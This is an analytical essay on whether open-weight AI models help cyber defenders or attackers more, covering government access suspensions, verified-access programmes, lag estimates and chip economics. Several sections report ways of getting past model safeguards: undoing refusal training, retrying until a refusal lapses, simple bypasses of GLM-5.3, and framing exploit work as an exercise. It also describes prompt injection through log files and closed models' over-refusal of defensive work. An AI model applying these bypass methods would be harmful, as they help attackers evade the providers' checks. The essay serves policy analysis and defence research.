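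NVFP4 is Nvidia's own four-bit number format. Umans, a company that hosts models, calculated in *GLM-5.2 NVFP4* that the format shrinks GLM-5.2's weights from about 744 gigabytes to 420. The chips then read about 22 gigabytes of weights for each token instead of 40, which makes the model faster. NVIDIA (2026) reports almost no loss of quality. On graduate-level science questions, for example, the compressed model scored 89.4 per cent and the eight-bit version 89.5. But Umans withdrew its own NVFP4 service because it did not find the output useful enough.

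Nvidia lists only Blackwell, a recent generation of its own chips, as compatible hardware. If the summaries are right, Nvidia helped defenders by making a powerful model easier for a security team to run, and also supported demand for its own products by making that version suit its chips.

The analysis probably added very little demand for chips, because it was a short job and Hugging Face may have run it on chips it already had. Claude would also have needed chips if it had accepted the work. Quantising also reduces the number of chips each user needs. Nvidia could still gain overall if the smaller version attracts enough new users, but a single investigation is not enough to establish whether it does.

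### The June shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A month before the intrusion, a US government order showed how suddenly users can lose access to a closed model. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether they were inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Its other models stayed available.

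The government gave no detailed written reason for its directive. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) traced the concern to Amazon, which had reportedly got Fable to write proofs of concept, short programs that demonstrate that a flaw is real. Security teams use them to understand and repair flaws, but attackers can also build on them. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix it, and that other public models could find the same minor flaws.

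Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised a protest letter, *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, that nearly 150 security leaders signed. UNB reported that the signatories included people from Adobe and Nvidia. They told the government that it had taken the best models away from defenders while adversaries were advancing quickly. Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research." Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, had seen Amazon's findings and described the prompts as defensive. She argued that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

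On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The government lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

The shutdown is good evidence that defenders can lose a closed model overnight through no fault of their own. Nobody could have shut down a copy of GLM-5.2 on a company's own server. But the signatories were asking for two closed models back, and their letter provides only limited support for open ones. They wrote that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi 2.7 could all reproduce the ability in dispute, so a defender who needed it could have switched to another closed model. A weaker open model would not have replaced Fable or Mythos for tasks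 that only those two could do.

### When a second supplier is not enough

A single point of failure is a part whose breakdown stops everything that depends on it. Nvidia and the signatories of the July letter use the phrase to describe reliance on a few closed models. The usual remedy is a substitute, which can be open or closed as long as it is unlikely to fail at the same time and for the same reason.

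Suppose a team has accounts with *n* providers, and each is unavailable with probability *p* when the team needs it. Suppose also that with probability *c* something disables all of them together. The chance that the team has no model is

*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*ⁿ.

If, for illustration, *p* is 2 per cent and *c* is 1 per cent, a team with one provider has no model about 3 per cent of the time, and a team with two has none about 1 per cent of the time. A third provider makes almost no difference, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause. A self-hosted model can reduce that risk if the shared cause does not affect it. If the team's own copy is down 5 per cent of the time, independently of the providers' outages, adding it to two providers lowers the chance of having no model to about 0.05 per cent.

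Self-hosting is thus more useful if closed providers tend to fail at the same time. The June directive affected only Anthropic, but Forlini reports that the administration also initially asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6 Sol until it could offer assurances about its safeguards. One policy could therefore plausibly limit several American models at once. Providers could also block the same kinds of requests, since they are all trying to stop similar misuse.

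Self-hosting has weak points of its own. An intruder who has taken over a company's network may also be able to reach the model, so the team has to keep it on separate machines. The log files the agent reads contain text that the attacker wrote, which could include instructions meant to hijack the agent. And if thousands of defenders download the same model, they share any flaw in it.

As a middle course, a team can pay a host to run an open-weight model and move to another host if the first withdraws it. This protects against losing a supplier, but the host still sees the team's data and may add its own filters.

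### Looking for results beyond one case

Hugging Face's investigation shows that an open model can do this work, but not how often defenders need one or how much better they do with it. The company had no comparison group and estimated the time saved itself. The signatories of the June letter say that many of them use "foundation and open-source models" for security audits every day. This is useful testimony from people who know the field, but they don't separate open models from closed ones or count the flaws that either found.

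GLM-5.2 trailed the American closed models in CAISI's hacking tests, but those tests mostly measured how well models build attacks. The skills partly overlap with those needed for defence, since a team often has to reproduce an attack before it can repair the flaw.

The Open Secure AI Alliance might eventually produce better evidence. At its launch, NVIDIA said that the alliance would work to fix and disclose vulnerabilities, and listed members' contributions:

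- Nvidia published NOOA, a research framework intended to make an agent's behavior easier to test and trace.
- Microsoft's MDASH sets several specialised agents to find exploitable flaws, debate them and prove that they are real.
- HPE contributes to SPIFFE and SPIRE, which let a network verify the identity of agents and services cryptographically.
- Hugging Face offered the PyTorch Foundation its Safetensors format, which stores weights in a way that prevents hidden code from running.
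- IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell supplies digitally signed patches for open-source software.
- SpaceXAI published the code of its Grok Build programming agent and said that it planned to release Grok's weights.

This is mostly software that surrounds a model, and much of it would be just as useful with a closed model, so it supports the case for open security tools more than the case for open weights. Some of it, including Safetensors and SPIFFE, is older than the alliance. Nvidia said it was also contributing model weights, but it did not say how many flaws anyone had found or fixed with them.

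A fair comparison would give open and closed models the same defensive tasks and count refusals as failures. For example, a closed model that refused half the tasks and completed 80 per cent of the rest would complete 40 per cent overall, so an open model that accepted every task and completed 60 per cent would be the better choice. If the closed model refused only a tenth of the tasks, it would complete 72 per cent, more than the open model.

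Refusals probably vary widely with the task. A closed model may refuse nearly every request from an investigator who submits live attack code, as happened to Hugging Face, but it is much less likely to refuse a programmer who asks for help repairing ordinary code. Hugging Face's experience may therefore be typical of forensic work but a poor guide to the rest of defence, where a stronger closed model could be more useful.

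### Giving verified defenders stronger closed models

Closed labs can refuse fewer requests without publishing any weights, by checking who their customers are. OpenAI does this through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. *OpenAI Scales Verified Access to GPT-5.4-Cyber for Defenders* describes the programme's expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Participants must prove their identity to use a model that OpenAI trained to be more permissive with defensive work, such as analysing a program without its source code.

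Anthropic's Project Glasswing is more selective. Until the June shutdown, only its vetted members could use Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Stamos said these models could turn proofs of concept into complete, autonomous attacks and that Fable could not. Anthropic gave selected defenders an ability it kept from the public, whereas a developer that publishes weights cannot choose who gets them.

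| | Ordinary closed account | Verified access | Self-hosted open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests containing attack code | Filters may block them | Fewer restrictions | No provider's filters; the user can remove trained refusals |
| Who receives the data | The provider | The provider | Only the user, or also a cloud company if the machines are rented |
| Who can end access | The provider or a government | The provider or a government | Nobody remotely, but a government can ban use |
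| Who can get it | Almost any customer | Approved people and teams | Anyone with enough computing power |

Verified access addresses refusals, but it does much less about the other two problems. The defender still sends data to the provider. Anthropic said in June that it keeps customer data for Fable for 30 days to study jailbreaks. That may be unacceptable to a company whose logs contain working passwords, at least until it has changed them. The June directive also took Mythos 5 away from Glasswing members, even though they had been vetted. When access began to return, the government decided which organisations got it first.

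Trusted Access also has limited reach. A programme of thousands of people is substantial but covers only a small share of those who defend networks. Hugging Face, one of the best-known companies in AI, joined only after the intrusion, when OpenAI brought it in. An organisation that first applies during an emergency may have to wait for approval while the attacker is still active. OpenAI could reduce this delay by enrolling many more defenders in advance, though each additional account gives an impostor another chance to gain access.

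People proposed different responses to the refusals. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argued that American companies should stop limiting their models on tasks that Chinese models readily perform, Forlini reports. OpenAI encouraged more defenders to apply for verified access, and Nvidia asked regulators to protect open models. Looser filters would help defenders, but also attackers who have accounts. Verified access avoids much of that risk and offers stronger models, so it looks like the better option for teams that can get it. Self-hosting is still better for data that must not leave the organisation, and is a useful backup if the closed service fails.

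### What it costs to run a large model

The weights of GLM-5.2 are free, but the machines are not. In the sample command that NVIDIA gives for its compressed version, the model runs across eight chips. Moonshot recommends at least 64 for Kimi K3. Rental prices vary, but at an assumed $5 per chip per hour the costs would be:

| Model | Chips | One day | Five-day investigation | One year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
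| GLM-5.2, Nvidia's version | 8 | $960 | $4,800 | $350,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 64 | $7,680 | $38,400 | $2.8 million |

These figures exclude the cost of engineers to set up and maintain the system. Even so, a medium-sized company could afford to rent enough chips to run GLM-5.2 during an emergency. It would have more trouble justifying $350,000 a year for a machine that is idle most of the time. A company that already runs AI models for other purposes can switch some of its chips to the investigation. Hugging Face was in roughly this position.

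Cheaper equipment may be enough for a team that can wait longer for answers. One reader commented under Hugging Face's disclosure that GLM-5.2 could run on four Sparks, the small desktop AI computers that Nvidia sells. Each has 128 gigabytes of memory, so four could hold the 420 gigabytes of compressed weights. They would answer much more slowly than a server with eight data-centre chips, and speed matters while an attacker is still inside the network.

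For occasional work, paying a host to run the model costs far less than buying or renting chips. If the model had to read 5,000 tokens for each of the 17,600 actions at Hugging Face, it would read 88 million tokens. At the $3 per million that most hosts charged for K3's input, reading them once would cost $264, plus a charge for the answers. The defender could avoid the closed labs' filters, but would have to trust the host with the data.

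The organisations that can comfortably keep a large model ready are therefore big technology companies, banks, governments and specialist security firms. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* warns that AI-enabled attacks also threaten hospitals and water treatment plants. Few of these could run a model like GLM-5.2 themselves. They could hire a security firm that does, but would then depend on it to protect their data and be available when needed.

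## How open weights help attackers

Hospitals may struggle to run a model like GLM-5.2, but a competent criminal group can download the same file as Hugging Face's security team or pay the same hosts to run it. If the group downloads the model, it can remove the safeguards and run it on machines that nobody else monitors, and the developer cannot take it back. Most security arguments against open weights are based on this loss of control.

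### What the developer gives up

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that anyone who has a model's weights can often easily reverse the training that makes it refuse requests. Filters outside the model give even less protection, because whoever runs the model can leave them out. AISI's testers seldom had to reverse the refusal training. When DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, they got past the refusal by repeating the attempt a few times.

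Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report bypassing its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. The exact bypass rate matters mainly for people who lack the skill or the chips to remove the model's refusals and must use it as released.

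Attackers who run a model on their own machines also escape the monitoring that a closed lab can do. Attackers who pay a hosting company to run the model are easier to monitor, but only if the company checks how its service is used. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, used GLM-5.3 through paid services to build attacks on the Firefox browser. They told the model that the task was a security exercise but otherwise behaved like real attackers. Neither the hosting companies nor Z.ai, the model's developer, blocked them.

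A developer cannot take back weights after publishing them, so doubt about what a model can do is a reason to wait before publishing. A model can prove more dangerous than expected long after its release, because people keep finding better tools and prompts for the same weights.

### Amodei's argument and the alliance's replies

Dario Amodei set out his position on Anthropic's website on 27 July, the day Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights. His greatest fear is that authoritarian governments will build stronger models than the United States, and he thinks whether they publish the weights is irrelevant to that danger. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will have serious alignment problems. He thinks open models may be riskier than closed ones in this respect, because developers lose control of the weights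 once they publish them.

He calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He opposes banning American businesses from using Chinese open models, because anyone planning an attack is unlikely to be a legitimate American business. Instead, he wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models.

He disagrees with the July open letter mainly about who benefits from broad access. He rejects the idea that such access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite is "at least as likely". His example is biology, and he gives no comparable argument for cyberattacks.

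NVIDIA does not mention Amodei in its statement for the Open Secure AI Alliance, but it responds to several of these points. It argues that the risks are not confined to open models. The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's closed models supports this, but the risks could still be much larger with one kind of model than the other.

NVIDIA also argues that closed weights do not stop "determined attackers" from seeking or exploiting powerful AI. This is probably true of well-funded intelligence agencies. It is less convincing for the many criminals who would give up, or be less effective, if the only good models were expensive and monitored.

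NVIDIA recommends strong safeguards, rules against malicious use, rigorous evaluation and rapid repair instead of restrictions. It adds that safety depends on everything around a model, including permissions, logs and identity checks. These controls help a company keep its own AI agent from doing damage, but an attacker will run the model without them.

### Marginal risk

Both sides agree that attackers can misuse open models, so the dispute is about the marginal risk, the harm that a release adds. Suppose attackers make *N*₀ attempts without the new model and *N*₁ with it, their chance of success is *p*₀ without it and *p*₁ with it, and each success does damage *D* on average. The marginal risk is then

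*D*(*N*₁*p*₁ − *N*₀*p*₀).

Defenders' use of the model lowers *p*₁, so the result can be negative, in which case the release has improved security.

An open model can do a lot of harm without being much better at hacking than the tools it replaces, if it is cheap enough that attackers make more attempts. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts and 4 per cent succeed. If a new open model raises the success rate to 5 per cent, they succeed 50 times instead of 40, so the model accounts for only ten successes, even if they used it in all 50. If it is also so cheap that they make 3,000 attempts, they succeed 150 times, and the model accounts for 110.

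How much an open model helps attackers depends heavily on what they could use instead. Uren wrote in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (June 2026) that open models had come so close to the best closed ones that debating access to Anthropic's Mythos had little point. By the same reasoning, one more open model of similar ability adds little risk. But every developer can use this reasoning to justify a release, and a year of releases may make attackers much more capable even if each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last.

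### What is known about criminal use

In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using programs that let an AI model plan an intrusion and operate hacking tools by itself. Security firms had developed such programs for red teaming, in which they attack a client's network with permission to find its weaknesses. Artex attracted the most attention. Attackers reportedly used it against the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

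The NCSC attributed the low cost of these attacks largely to the wide availability of such programs "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API lets other software use a model, and these resellers sell that access illegally.

The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the NCSC said that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The programs worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run in large numbers. They were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that later versions might be stealthier. So far, AI seems to have increased the number of attempted attacks more than their sophistication.

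Instead of using open models, criminals can buy resold access to closed ones. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes one possible source of this access. Attackers exploited a flaw in LiteLLM, a program that connects companies to AI services, within 36 hours and targeted databases that held keys to those services. A stolen key lets criminals use a closed model at the victim's expense. But the provider's filters still apply, and the provider can cancel the key, so stolen access is less useful to attackers than a model they control.

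The NCSC referred to open models "or" resold access, and gave no figures for either. Sophos says such figures are hard to produce because AI often leaves no trace in the records of an attack. In one unusual case, Sophos could examine the methods of attackers because they had left their development software on a device.

Closed labs can count misuse of their own models, but nobody can do the same for open models that attackers run themselves. The law firm Mishcon de Reya makes this point about Anthropic's misuse reports, and adds that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid monitoring. The published cases therefore probably understate how important open models are to attackers.

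Counting newly discovered flaws does not solve the problem, because the count rises when defenders find flaws as well as when attackers do. So many critical flaws came to light in October 2026 that people called it "Black October", which prompted Lambert (2026) to re-examine his views in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. His best guess was that more people and money were going into repairing the internet, and he took reports of overstretched emergency responders as a sign of "the system working".

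Attacks began to rise in September, after Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, which suggests that the model may have contributed. But attackers were also adopting new hacking programs and buying resold access in those months, so the timing alone cannot show how much of the rise was due to GLM-5.3.

### How far open models trail in hacking

If closed models acquire a dangerous ability first, defenders with access to them have some time to prepare before anyone can download a model with the same ability. Several groups have estimated how long:

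| Source | Open-weight model | Comparable closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, tests during 2025 | Releases from January to September 2025 | – | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | The best of 6 to 7 months earlier | 6 to 7 months |
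| AISI, December 2026, new simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 | About 5 months |

For its July estimate, AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a code, and also had them attack simulated company networks. One of these networks has about 20 machines, and a complete attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025.

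AISI has more confidence in the results from the short tasks because it has many more of them than simulated networks. The networks also had no staff or software defending them, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-defended company. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

The October estimate comes from *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, in which Barry compared models on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Counting back six to seven months from August puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of about February, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues still compare GLM-5.3 to Mythos Preview, because both can build complete attacks without human help. GLM-5.3 could have that ability and still be worse than Mythos Preview at building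 attacks.

Open models seem to trail closed ones by more in hacking than in general. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months across all abilities for the first part of 2026. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, which gives the five-month lag in the table. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the lag had "broadly held" since July while open models became much more capable, but the lag can't be relied on to stay the same.

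The lag also doesn't reflect differences in price. A 100-million-token run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For $1,000, an attacker could make about 12 attempts with either Opus model or 840 with DeepSeek. The DeepSeek model is less capable, but that may not matter against thousands of poorly protected targets.

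### What defenders must finish in time

The lag helps only if defenders use it to fix vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview first to selected organisations, which found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. But users remain exposed until they install the fixes.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the speed of these repairs. If defenders close half of the remaining flaws every *h* months, the share still open after a lag of *L* months is

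2^(−*L*/*h*).

With a lag of six and a half months, defenders who halve the number of unfixed flaws every two months have about 11 per cent left when the open model arrives. Defenders who take six months to halve the number have 47 per cent left. If the lag shrinks to four months, the shares rise to 25 and 63 per cent.

An open-weight developer can extend this lag by delaying release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai postponed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, and said it would use the time to test and strengthen its controls. Two weeks is short compared with the lag, but a software maker that already knew of a flaw could ship a fix in that time.

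Once the open model is released, defenders have much less time to deal with each new flaw. When the makers of open-source software publish a fix, anyone can read it and work out what was wrong, often before users receive the update. Security specialists call the time between the published fix and the update the patch gap. Ament and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users, and the model built a web page that could steal a file from a visitor's computer.

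It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The researchers spent over $100,000 in total, most of it beforehand on experiments and a realistic test environment, so a beginner could not have done this from scratch for $1,000. They spent a similar amount attacking Google Chrome, but every attempt failed.

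The attacks on the latest versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. Work with an open model therefore made Firefox safer as well as showing how to attack it. The researchers do not say whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall.

Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, which is quick for the industry but still leaves far more than 12 hours between updates. Ament and colleagues advise software makers to keep fixes private until they can ship them. On 1 December the NCSC told organisations to expose less of their systems to the internet and to install updates within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

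Releasing a model's weights improves network security overall if it helps defenders prevent more damage than it helps attackers cause through unpatched flaws. Most of that benefit has to come from defenders who had no access to a comparable closed model, because the others could already do the work. Hugging Face had no such access in July.

Attackers may benefit sooner than defenders. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). While an attacker can let an agent try things and fail, a hospital cannot let one change its systems unsupervised, and may need weeks to test an update on medical equipment.

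The release of a powerful open model therefore probably helps some targets and harms others. A browser maker that can update most of its users automatically has a good chance of gaining. Organisations that install updates slowly and have nobody to run the model for them are more likely to lose, at least for the first few months.

### Why biology is different

The lag offers much less protection in biology than in software, where a maker can send a fix to millions of computers in a day. Anthropic's chief executive worries that sufficiently capable models could help people quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons with widely available materials, whereas defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American covid vaccine programme. Regulators authorised the first vaccines within a year of the outbreak, but making enough doses and vaccinating people took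 much longer.

Governments can prepare some defences without knowing the pathogen, for example by stockpiling protective equipment or checking who orders synthetic DNA. Six months would be enough to start on these, but hardly enough to finish. AISI warns against generalising from its hacking results to other fields, so the lag in biology may be longer or shorter.

A model can carry out a cyberattack by itself, but someone who wants to make a pathogen still has to obtain materials and do difficult laboratory work. Releasing a model's weights may therefore raise the chance of success only slightly. A slight increase could still matter because the damage could be enormous. If a release added a one-in-10,000 chance of a pandemic that kills ten million people, expected deaths would rise by 1,000.

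There is little evidence on how much released models help attackers. In its biology tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI scored the answers for willingness and detail, not accuracy. The safety group SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Neither result shows how much further a malicious person would get with the model than with textbooks, the internet and older models.

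Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to estimate how much the model could help attackers. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as good as possible at dangerous biology and hacking tasks, as a determined attacker might. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, and in biology it was at most slightly ahead of the open models people could already download. This is a sensible way to measure marginal risk because it assumes that someone will remove the safeguards. But the model tested is now well over a year old and much weaker than Kimi K3.

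NVIDIA's statement is about cybersecurity and does not mention biology. NVIDIA argues that defenders need open models to keep up with attackers. This argument depends on defenders being able to act quickly on what the models find, so it does not apply to pathogens.

### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

Refusal training is easy to undo because it leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model and only trains the model not to use it. Some researchers have instead tried to keep the knowledge out. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed texts on potentially dangerous biology from the training data and trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtering caused no measurable loss of unrelated abilities.

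The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few dozen. But the models could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt, so an attacker could supply it by connecting a model to a search engine. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the filtered models, and a larger model might infer more of the missing knowledge from the remaining data.

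Filters also miss some texts. Amodei says research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on "modular training strategies" may be promising for open models. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) tests one way to separate a model's knowledge into parts. During training, texts on a chosen subject change only certain weights, which the developer deletes before release. The researchers used this method to remove knowledge of biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring that knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did when an earlier method had removed it after training. An attack therefore takes more computation but is still possible.

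Both methods are better suited to preventing biological misuse than hacking. A developer can leave out specialised work on dangerous viruses and still sell a model that is useful to most customers. But it can hardly leave out the knowledge needed to find security flaws, because programmers need much of it to write secure code. AISI concludes that no current approach guarantees safety, though combining several could reduce the risk.

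Such safeguards also have to be widespread to work. If Moonshot filtered its training data and Z.ai did not, an attacker would download Z.ai's model.

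## How free models can raise or lower demand for chips

Free models often lead customers to buy more chips, as people who call Nvidia's support for open weights a sales strategy assume. But a free model can also reduce chip sales if it needs less computing than the model it replaces, or if it takes customers from a closed lab that would have spent part of their money on chips for training. Whether chip sales rise or fall depends largely on how much more people use AI when it gets cheaper.

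### Complements and coal

Two products are complements if a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other. Cheaper flights to Miami, for example, can help the city's hotels fill more rooms. The programmer Joel Spolsky used this idea in *Strategy Letter V* (Joel on Software, 2002) to explain why large companies were paying to develop free software. "Smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements," he wrote. To commoditise a product is to get many sellers competing with interchangeable versions of it, so that its price falls close to its cost.

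In Spolsky's account, Microsoft licensed its operating system to IBM but kept the right to license it to other manufacturers. As competition made computers cheaper, Microsoft sold more copies. Sun and HP sold hardware, so they wanted cheaper software to increase demand for their machines, and they paid programmers to improve Gnome, a free desktop system.

AI models and AI chips are complements too. In The Daily Upside's *Nvidia Underscores Support for Open-Source AI, a Boon for Hardware Spending*, Bill Wong, a research fellow at Info-Tech Research Group, says Nvidia is removing the cost of the software, so its business customers "have more money for hardware". The Next Platform's *The Open Agentic AI World According To Nvidia* (2026) suggests Nvidia may be the only company that can afford to give models away, because it earns the money back on AI systems.

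Spolsky thought hardware companies would find this strategy very hard, because customers may keep an expensive program to avoid the trouble of switching to a free one. Switching between language models is easier, especially through a marketplace such as OpenRouter, but customers still don't choose on price alone. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that open models cost about 90 per cent less than closed models with similar benchmark scores, yet had only about a quarter of OpenRouter's traffic in December 2025.

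Spolsky also thought Sun had harmed itself with Java, which lets the same program run on any company's computers. Java made it easier for Sun's customers to buy hardware elsewhere. An open model that runs well on any company's chips could make it easier for Nvidia's customers to do the same.

An open model may also need less computing than the closed model it replaces. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient, because cheaper steam power encouraged people to use much more of it. Economists call this extra use a rebound. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026) explains that coal use still falls if the rebound is smaller than the saving, but rises if it is larger. In the same way, a more efficient open model can lower or raise demand for chips, depending on how much more people use AI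 as a result.

### A simple model of chip spending

Economists have recently modelled open-weight AI, but mostly to answer other questions. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) treats access to weights mainly as something that makes a model cheaper to adapt, and counts computing as a separate cost. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) comes closer to the argument about complements. In its theory, software companies combine a language model with computing, and pay only for the computing when the model is open. But it examines when a technology company should open its own model, not what chip makers gain, which a short calculation can show.

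Let the price of using a model be

*p* = *c* + *m*,

where *c* is the cost of the computing for one unit of use, say a million tokens, and *m* is the seller's markup. For simplicity, treat all of *c* as spending on chips, although some of it pays for electricity and buildings. A closed lab's markup has to cover research, staff and training as well as any profit.

A host doesn't pay for training and competes with other hosts selling the same open model, so its markup is usually smaller. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) found that the fastest services for Meta's open Llama 3 models in 2024 appeared to charge less than twice the cost of renting the chips. A company that runs the model on its own chips avoids the host's markup, but its *c* may be higher because its chips are often idle.

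The amount of use, *Q*, depends on the price:

*Q* = *k* *p*^(−*ε*).

Here *k* stands for the size of the market, and *ε* is the price elasticity, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by one per cent. If a closed lab spends a share *r* of its markup on chips for training, total spending on chips is

*S* = *cQ* + *rmQ*.

For a host, *r* is zero.

The illustrative numbers below describe a closed model and two open models that are equally good. The "heavy" open model needs as much computing as the closed model, and the "light" one needs a quarter as much. The closed lab spends half its markup on chips for training.

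| Per unit of use | Closed model | Heavy open model | Light open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 10 | 5 | 1.25 |
| Computing | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Markup | 6 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Chips for training | 3 | 0 | 0 |

If all users move from the closed model to the heavy one, the price halves and use rises by a factor of 2^*ε*. Each unit of use needs as much computing as before, so spending on chips for inference rises by the same factor. That factor is above 1 as long as users respond to the price at all.

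If they all move to the light model instead, the price falls to an eighth and use rises by a factor of 8^*ε*, but each unit needs only a quarter of the computing. Inference spending changes by a factor of 8^*ε*/4, so it rises only if *ε* exceeds 2/3. Economists usually put this threshold at 1 because they assume that the price falls in proportion to the resource saved. It is lower here because the price falls by more than the cost of computing.

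But the closed lab also bought chips for training. For each unit of use, it spent 4 on inference and 3 on training, or 7 in all. When its users leave for the heavy model, total chip spending rises only if 4 × 2^*ε* is more than 7, which requires an elasticity above about 0.81. For the light model, 8^*ε* must be more than 7, so the elasticity must be above about 0.94.

The next table shows chip spending after all the users have switched, where 100 is the level before.

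| Elasticity | Heavy model, inference only | Heavy model, including training | Light model, inference only | Light model, including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 141 | 81 | 71 | 40 |
| 0.7 | 162 | 93 | 107 | 61 |
| 1.0 | 200 | 114 | 200 | 114 |
| 1.1 | 214 | 122 | 246 | 141 |

When elasticity is 1, users spend the same total whatever the price. Wong describes this case, in which a company with a fixed budget uses its software savings to buy hardware. Chip makers receive 70% of what users pay the closed lab and 80% of what they pay the hosts, so chip spending rises by a seventh. When elasticity is well below 1, users keep much of what they save, and chip makers can lose revenue.

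In general, a switch from a closed model (marked 0) to an open one (marked 1) raises chip spending if

(*p*₀/*p*₁)^*ε* > (*c*₀ + *rm*₀)/*c*₁.

The result depends heavily on *r*, the share of its markup that the closed lab spends on chips for training. If *r* were zero, the heavy model would raise chip spending at any elasticity above zero. If the lab spent its whole markup on training chips, the elasticity would have to exceed 1.32. When only some users switch, the thresholds stay the same but the change in spending is smaller.

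A chip maker therefore gains from open weights only under certain conditions. It fares worst when a very efficient open model takes customers from a lab that was spending heavily on training. The calculation leaves out the chips that the open model's developer buys for training, which add to the chip maker's sales if they come from that company.

### How closed labs respond

In the example, a closed lab that loses customers cuts its spending on training in proportion. A real lab may not, particularly if investors are paying for the chips. It might even train more to stay ahead. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, found that a leading new model on OpenRouter typically loses half its share of revenue within twelve weeks, mostly to newer models from rival companies. A lab that stops training would therefore soon lose much of its business.

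However, the same economists' theory implies that stronger rivals make each improvement less profitable for a lab, unless its model has more than about two thirds of the market. No model in their data had a share that large. Competition from open models could therefore either raise or lower training budgets.

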